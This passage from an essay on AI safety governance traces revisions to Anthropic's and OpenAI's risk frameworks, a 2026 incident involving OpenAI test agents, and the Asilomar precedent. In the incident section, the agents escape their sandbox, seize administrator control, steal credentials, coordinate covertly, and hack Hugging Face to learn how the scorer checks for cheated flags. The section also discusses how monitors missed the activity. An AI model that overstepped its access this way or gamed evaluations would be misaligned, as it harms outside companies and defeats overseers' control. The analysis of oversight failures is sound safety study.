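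| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay only models that could greatly speed up research, and only if it had a clear lead or its rivals had strong safeguards | It could not commit alone to the strongest safeguards, which became recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a note that it might pause in other cases too | No change |

Williams and Freund discuss the exceptions in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They point out that the first version made an exception for an emergency, meaning something like a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. A year later, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards was enough to justify an exception. The pledge had therefore become conditional sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. Many readers still took it as binding and, according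 to Williams and Freund, the company didn't correct them.

The second version also followed some small breaches of the first. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, and left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. In one area, it did not design its tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold gap in effective compute between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic judged that none of this put its models' safety at much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates.

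NASA's managers also relaxed rules that they had failed to meet. Anthropic had better reasons for its changes, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability and nobody knew how to measure the sixfold margin. But a company that changes a rule after breaking it is judging its own conduct, and Anthropic also decided that its breaches were harmless. The same revision made the policy stricter in another way, by requiring staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold instead of relying on a fixed list of tests.

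### First use of the stronger safeguards

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its October 2024 plans described four layers of protection. The company would vet users who needed looser restrictions, and classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time. A simpler model would scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff would have a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks.

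In its account of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) writes that it developed more accurate classifiers to meet its own standard. It also explains that when models had clearly approached some thresholds without definitively passing them, it applied the safeguards anyway. This is good evidence that a written limit can change what a company does, since Anthropic accepted restrictions on its main product without being sure that the thresholds had been passed. But it also reports that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so the episode provides little evidence of how the company would treat a limit that threatened its market position.

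Anthropic had also changed the rules shortly before it activated ASL-3 in May 2025. In March it dropped its original plan to define the tests for each level before training models that needed the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, rather than only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. That is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the earlier standard.

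### Thresholds that became hard to rule out

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer say with confidence whether its models had crossed some of the policy's capability thresholds. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers questions about a pathogen may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial with real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

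AI research raised a similar problem. Under version 2.2, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make an "affirmative case", with evidence, that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which included some of what an affirmative case would cover.

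Two weeks later, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect and replaced AI R&D-4 with a single, much higher threshold: a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic added a category for sabotage by models with access to sensitive systems, so it was still concerned about the danger behind the old threshold. But removing AI R&D-4 also removed the promise of an affirmative case, just as the company was finding it hard to show that the promise didn't yet apply.

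Anthropic has since reworded the new threshold twice. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if it doubles the rate of AI progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

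Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a shortage of chips halves it. Progress continues at ninefold a year, and Anthropic decided in July that this would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may stay steady. However, the pace could jump as soon as the shortage ended, even if the model hadn't changed. Anthropic also uses the same definition to determine when it must consider delaying a model and when outsiders must review its risk assessment.

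In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to cover less damaging weapons but require the model to provide more expertise. In February, a model would have crossed it by significantly helping a threat actor, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, weapons about as damaging as COVID-19 have been enough, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that significantly helped an expert team without replacing the specialist could therefore have crossed the February threshold but not the May one. Anthropic wrote that the new wording follows the actual danger more closely, and scarce expertise may well be the main obstacle for such a team.

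The May wording includes one good protection against drift, which is a fixed baseline. Anthropic compares what a team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI had instead compared GPT-2's credibility scores with those of the previous model.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do frontier safety research. In 2023 Anthropic had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models became this capable, but they had moved slowly. Some of the protections it had expected to need might also be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a finding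 by RAND, a research institute, that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it wrote that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept the ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved security roughly strong enough to keep states from stealing a model's weights into the second group.

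To make up for the lost pledge, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if these are significantly more dangerous than the public ones. A separate roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve it.

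Anthropic now promises to delay only for models that cross the AI research threshold, and only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor who will have one can show that the model is safe. Neither condition is met in a close race against one careless rival, which is when Rasmussen's model predicts the strongest push towards the boundary and when a company most needs something to hold it back. The burden of proof has also shifted, because Anthropic must now have evidence about its rivals before it is obliged to stop, and it concedes that it will often lack the information.

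Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more favourable after studying it. They think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends the release anyway will not have the same effect. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. Their other main complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports.

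Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has stressed another reason for it. If crossing a threshold means a very expensive safeguard or a halt, a company has a motive to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. Lower stakes could lead companies to assess their models more honestly. This argument is serious, because the difficulty over Opus 4.6 shows how much room there is for a convenient judgement. But lowering the stakes also means that Anthropic now has to do less when it finds that a model is dangerous.

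### Telling learning from drift

Revision alone is not a sign of drift, since a company that never revised its limits would be stuck with the guesses of 2023. It is more useful to ask what the company learned. Anthropic learned that its tests gave unclear answers and that fixed lists of safeguards went out of date, which are findings about the danger and how to measure it. The argument about rivals is different. Anthropic considered and rejected it in 2023, in the footnote on other companies' models. Anthropic later changed its view of how governments and competitors would behave, and therefore what it was willing to promise, but the danger from an unsafe model stayed the same.

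Timing also helps show why a limit was changed. A limit changed long before any model approaches it was probably changed on principle, but Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 when its latest model was close to it. However, the changes have both tightened and loosened the policy, which looks better than steady loosening would. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped sharing the complete reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, and the others get a version with a few deletions.

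The policy's history doesn't fit Vaughan's idea of normalisation well, because Anthropic announced and explained the largest change, so everyone at the company must have noticed it. It is closer to Rasmussen's account, in which competition pushes people towards the boundary through decisions that each make sense. Anthropic could make the two easier to tell apart by reporting where each new model stands under the old thresholds as well as the current ones. Readers could then see whether Anthropic had moved a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

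Written limits also cover only the dangers that a company chooses to include. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a capability under assessment in version 2.2 of its policy, then removed them without explanation in version 3.0. Six weeks later it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations because of the model's abilities in computer security. This was its most cautious release of the year, yet its policy had no threshold for the danger involved. Discretion worked in that case, but a company can withdraw a discretionary precaution without revising any rule.

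### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, has two levels for each of three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human help.

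The framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not meaningfully rise, and it must stay more protective than the rival. The second version of Anthropic's policy similarly set a high standard that competition could lower. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has started from a lower standard, which it promises to raise only if its rivals are careful or far behind. OpenAI's written commitment is therefore stronger, provided it keeps to the conditions.

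OpenAI's framework is weakest at its highest risk level, Critical. In 2025, OpenAI did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company has since rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity without adding those safeguards to the framework. The group complains that OpenAI is choosing its precautions for Astra as the need arises. These include isolated test environments, stronger protection of the weights and extra monitoring, and may well be adequate. But OpenAI was choosing them while it planned to release the model soon, and limits written in advance should avoid that kind of pressure. Anthropic left a similar gap, since it never fully defined its level 4.

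On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, with practices that go beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain considers the newer framework a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The group says it omits the rule that OpenAI stops development when a model reaches the Critical level, applies mostly to models used outside the company, and makes consulting outside experts optional. Because California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, the group doubts how committed the company is to the parts it left out.

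The newer framework covers more kinds of danger than the Preparedness Framework, which does not track harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate categories. "Narrower" is therefore only partly right, though the newer framework does require OpenAI to do less about these dangers on the points the group lists.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while OpenAI did not change its Preparedness Framework, despite a promise to review it at least once a year. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would update the framework, after its agents had broken into another company's systems and its early tests had suggested that Astra might be Critical. By September, the existing version was seventeen months old and did not mention OpenAI's new legal structure.

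## The Hugging Face incident of 2026: warnings seen and not acted on

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers when the company may release a model and, at the highest level of risk, when it may continue developing one. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff also needed to know when to stop a test that was going wrong. AI agents in an internal test of hacking skill broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they ran code on dozens of its servers, collected credentials and downloaded private source code.

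On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that described, with dates, what its staff had noticed since May. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, studied how the agents had behaved. OpenAI did not ask them to judge its response, which was outside the scope of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the decisions staff made therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

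### Why the safeguards were off

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to find the most its models could do so it could choose suitable safeguards for release. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public statement, on 21 July, that it ran the test without the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products, and some could reason for far longer than a customer's agent can.

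Capability elicitation requires turning off classifiers like these, which explains why nothing blocked the agents. It doesn't explain why nobody was watching their reasoning, because a monitor that only reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff doesn't affect the score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already ran such monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

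The standing instructions are a less clear case. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software set-up. This precaution would have little downside if it left the hacking scores unchanged, but it might also make an agent less persistent at its real task. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not disclosed the prompt it gave the agents. Readers of OpenAI's report can't tell how clearly the agents had been told to stay inside the test.

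Some agents also had tasks that they probably could not complete honestly. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used the board and about 700 that joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

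### What staff knew and what they decided

| Date in 2026 | Who knew, and what | What they could stop | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unclear, since OpenAI has not described the team's authority | Nothing that ended the activity, which continued in June |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to ExploitGym and found agents using a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach further into the network | The evaluation run | On-call staff advised that stopping was not required |
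| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | The service and the tests that relied on it | Took the service offline, closed the known holes and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Leaders of the incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance | The restart | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's announcement that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose it was | Its own tests, if it had suspected them | Asked Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
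| 19 July | Responders traced a new alert about internal credentials to ExploitGym | All ExploitGym runs | Began stopping them five and a half hours after the alert |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved | The test itself | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The earliest reported warning is missing from OpenAI's account. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that, months before the breach, two employees emailed executives to say nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The New York Times, which first published the article, had seen the messages. A longer reprint in DT Next adds that executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The workers said no new security measures followed.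 A spokesperson said OpenAI takes such concerns seriously.

Those executives could have ordered monitoring for every test, and the employees had warned them about the gap that mattered in July. But the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a launch date does not directly explain any hurry in testing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was in the same evaluations and played a smaller part in the attack.

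The warning was specific by late May, when agents were making unauthorised outside connections, one of the risks OpenAI had designed its network controls to prevent. Metz and Stone reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, that OpenAI knew of these connections at the time. At least one team knew, but OpenAI describes it only as "an internal team", so it is unclear whom the team told or whether it could have stopped a run.

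The decision on 27 June is harder to understand, because the responders had traced the alert to its source. OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call staff's advice. The staff may have thought that activity resembling an attack was normal for a hacking test, but the agents' assigned targets did not include OpenAI's internal network. Agents had taken administrator control of the shared service the day before, and they kept it until the failure on 4 July. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably have exposed the takeover a week earlier.

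On 5 July responders treated the takeover as a serious intrusion and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. But within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet again by another route. The model that later led the attack had been in training while agents could use the first message board and the forbidden internet access, and repairing the service did not change what it had learned. According to OpenAI, the responders of 27 June had already linked the message board to ExploitGym, but a week later the leaders of the next response did not know the board existed.

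Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it on its own systems. On 17 July, OpenAI was still contacting Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's cloud and took control of a research cluster in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, which suggested the two companies were investigating the same incident.

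Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported for Axios that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company largely accepts this. It wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its summary, published the same day, that they "should have".

### What better monitors would have changed

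OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote very openly about cheating in their reasoning. But OpenAI tested the monitors on an attack it had already studied, and it had tuned them for its review of past runs to catch the kinds of behaviour the attack involved. Monitors usually do better on such a case than on a new one. The number of harmless runs they would also have flagged matters just as much, because staff soon learn to ignore a system that often raises false alarms.

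An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. A page on 9 or 10 July might have been harder to dismiss, since it could have included quotes from agents discussing how to attack another company. But the people who received it would still have had no clear instruction to stop the run.

### Why the tests kept running

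Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had normalised deviance in Vaughan's sense. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites an employee who told TIME that models had escaped from their sandboxes (isolated test environments) before, and that staff tried to close the hole each time. Other people told Reuters that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. If escapes and patches had become routine, the advice of 27 June and the quick restart in July would both have seemed normal.

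But normalisation requires people to see a sign repeatedly and accept it each time, as NASA's booster managers did for years. The signs in OpenAI's report mostly appeared within six weeks, and different people saw them. OpenAI also did not accept every escape: according to The Decoder, shortly before OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack became public, the company stopped another internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox. A record of the earlier escapes, with the reason for continuing after each, would show how far the theory applies.

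OpenAI's own account points more towards divided responsibility. The company wrote that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident or security incident. A security team that finds an intruder closes the hole and changes the passwords, as responders did on 5 July. An alignment team, which works on whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, would be more likely to ask why agents that were supposed to work alone were cooperating, and whether they would do it again. The people who saw the agents cooperating in May apparently did not handle the response in July.

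This is the best explanation of the restart on 7 July, but it works less well for 27 June, when responders could see both the message board and the network activity. It cannot explain the executives' reported reply, since they were senior to both kinds of team. It is also a fairly comfortable explanation for a company to give, because it implies no individual made a bad decision.

OpenAI's other main defence is that the attack was the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called it unprecedented. Few people would have guessed in May that notes left in a file store would lead to hundreds of agents attacking another company. This is a good reason for underestimating how bad the outcome could be, but a much weaker one for letting the tests continue, because an unauthorised internet connection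 was a familiar danger that OpenAI had built controls to prevent.

These explanations account least well for the advice of 27 June. The most likely reason seems to be normalisation, in which staff no longer saw hacking-like activity from a hacking test as a reason to stop, but this is a guess, because OpenAI has not published their reasoning. Hindsight also makes the alert look clearer than it was. How seriously staff should have taken it depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI's report does not include that number.

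Schedule pressure may have contributed to all of these decisions, as Rasmussen's model would predict. The executives' reply is the most direct evidence of that pressure. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### Breaches during tests at other companies

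According to DT Next, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most advanced AI escaped from tests and attacked other computer systems without their knowledge. OpenAI likewise failed to notice an attack by its own models while it was happening.

Four companies with different leaders and safety policies have now had the same kind of accident. This makes it hard to blame OpenAI's culture alone, and suggests that testing powerful models had become more dangerous than any of the companies realised. OpenAI made a similar argument in its answer to the lawsuit, saying that every major AI lab had identified the problem.

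OpenAI still has the most known incidents, including the ones that experts consider most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and a critic of the company, told the newspaper that very bad security and sloppy training made this partly "an OpenAI-specific problem", though he thought other companies were not much better. OpenAI's higher count may also partly reflect a more thorough search, because the company searched millions of past runs after July.

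### The 30-minute rule

Most of OpenAI's remedies deal with containment and monitoring. It now requires reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is putting risky tests behind two separate layers of network isolation and training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It also paused some training. In August it was still developing a tool that would let responders halt all tests of a given type at once, and had promised to define which teams must join a response and who may stop or restart a run.

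The largest change to how people make decisions is a time limit for responding to the most severe alerts. When a reasoning monitor raises one, for example about a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas now the same uncertainty would be a reason to pause. Responders would have had to show that the June alert was false, so even knowing where the activity came from would not have been enough, because the alert was true. The rule also makes a pause easier for a junior employee to defend, since the people who want to continue must produce the evidence. Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice-president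 who changed his mind the night before Challenger's launch, had no deadline of this kind to rely on.

A faster response would have mattered on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 Universal Time, so a half-hour limit would have expired at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. However, that alert came from an ordinary security tool, as did the one on 27 June, and the warning in May came from people. OpenAI has applied the 30-minute limit to its reasoning monitors and is working on similar triggers for security signals and employees' reports. Until those have an equally firm default, warnings like the ones in May or June might not trigger a time limit.

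The rule also depends on which alerts count as "most severe". METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one agent in every thousand, a batch of 20,000 would produce 20 false alarms, each taking up to half an hour of three teams' time. Staff would have good reason to narrow the definition, and after enough sensible adjustments the rule might no longer apply to an alert like the one in June. OpenAI could guard against this by publishing how many severe alerts it receives, how many lead to a pause and how often it changes the definition.

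Half an hour is also a long time for software that can act in seconds. OpenAI is building a system to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page, and says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. Raemer Schreiber's 1946 warning about remote operation without a fast shut-off applies here. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay, but people would still have to decide when a test was safe to restart, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

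## Builders who asked for limits: Asilomar and the AI employees' letters

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face breach worked for the company that built the models, just as Roger Boisjoly worked for the company that built the shuttle's boosters. They are counterexamples to the idea that builders push systems to their limits and other people restrain them, but a few individuals could be exceptions. Builders in two fields have also asked for limits publicly and as a group. Molecular biologists called for a halt to some of their own experiments in 1974, and the US government had rules in place two years later. In 2026, more than a thousand AI company employees asked the government to prepare a way to slow AI development, while they continued to build AI themselves.

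### The experiment Janet Mertz gave up

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different sources. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, began working towards putting genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that she explained the plan in 1971 at a summer course run by Robert Pollack. Pollack was afraid that the bacteria could spread a cancer gene among people, and he contacted Berg to insist that the experiment stop. Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz hadn't seriously considered the risk before, but she already had doubts about genetic engineering, and she told Berg she would not go on.

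Everyone in this dispute was a biologist, and the student who would have done the experiment gave it up before Berg, her professor, was convinced. He heard more objections that summer in Sicily, where about eighty scientists stayed up until midnight drinking beer and arguing about the hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy animal genes in bacteria. The experiment raised the fear that dangerous genes could escape from a laboratory inside a living organism. It also suggested that bacteria could make drugs.

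### The moratorium and the conference

*A Controversy On Tape* recounts how biologists at a conference that June decided to make their concerns public. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. *Trust in Science* quotes their worry about new infectious elements "whose biological properties cannot be completely predicted in advance". They chose to wait because of the kind of uncertainty that NASA treated as a reason to launch.

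About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They argued for three days. On the last evening, lawyers told them they could be liable if an experiment made somebody ill, which seems to have made agreement easier. The next morning they approved the organisers' draft with only a few votes against. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions.

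The Asilomar participants agreed on two principles, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: researchers should plan containment as part of each experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. *CRISPR as agent* calls the four levels of physical containment the meeting's most significant outcome. At the lowest level, scientists wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. The highest level required airlocks, showers and air pressure low enough that air would leak inwards. Scientists could also use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, so that safety did not depend entirely on physical barriers and careful staff.

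The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and prohibited some experiments. It began loosening the rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most routine gene cloning was exempt or needed only ordinary precautions.

NIH had better evidence for loosening its rules than a run of years without trouble, which distinguishes this case from the drift that preceded the shuttle accidents. Government scientists had tried to produce the feared harm. At the highest level of containment, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that pressure from scientists and industry also drove the loosening, and that the reassuring evidence covered only some of the hazards. A test of one virus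 in one kind of bacterium can't settle the question for every experiment, but half a century of gene cloning has not produced the epidemic that Pollack feared.

### Why the pause held

Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium, although nobody could enforce it. Few laboratories had the necessary enzymes and skills, and the people who signed the letter ran several of the best of those laboratories, so they were giving up their own experiments. The letter also covered only particular experiments and promised a meeting within months. The containment levels then gave researchers a way to resume.

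Academic scientists also had little to gain from cheating. They built careers by publishing, and a paper about a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. After 1976, a laboratory that broke the rules could also lose its NIH grant.

Commercial interests soon tested these arrangements. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at Boyer's university broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it control the technology safely, but Yi finds little evidence that anyone controlled it safely during the insulin race. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, though these companies generally said they followed them.

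### What the scientists left out

The biologists decided most of this among themselves. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the international treaty on biological weapons that took effect a month later. Lawyers and journalists attended, but the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Ethan Signer, a biologist who had taught Mertz, had already asked "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied". Critics cited by Yi say the participants reduced such questions to technical risk and excluded people the technology might affect. One participant later complained that the conference had done almost nothing about the influence of big business on universities.

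In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel allowed the work to go ahead in early 1977 with a few extra safeguards. This showed that outsiders could take part, which weakens the argument that only specialists could judge the risk. The organisers had a better defence in that participants would probably not have agreed on anything in four days if the meeting had also covered patents and eugenics.

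### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, while safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. The promise was open to interpretation, because OpenAI never said publicly how it would count the 20% or when in the four years the team would get it. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

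Vox reported in the same week that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. People who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking equity that The New York Times put at about $1.7 million. He had left after "losing confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", as quoted by CoinGeek. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents that allowed the company to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promises.

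The clause could discourage employees from speaking as long as they believed OpenAI might use it, even though the company may well never have done so.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

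| Statement | Signers | What they asked for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium letter, July 1974 | 11 molecular biologists | Scientists should postpone two kinds of experiment at once | Scientists complied, and NIH issued guidelines in 1976 |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 current and former AI staff | Companies should drop bans on criticism, support open discussion, let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not punish people who go public when that fails | OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline |
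| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI staff at launch | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

### More than a thousand signatures

The third statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026), appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Its signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* counted more than 1,100 signers on 28 July, and Fortune (2026) put the total above 1,300 by September. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists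 of OpenAI and Meta, and Leike.

A petition signed by a chief executive is no longer a staff protest against management. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic therefore risked little by signing, whereas the OpenAI staff of 2024 had hidden their names.

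The signers also committed themselves to very little. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one later, enforced on everyone by a third party. Some signers went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop.

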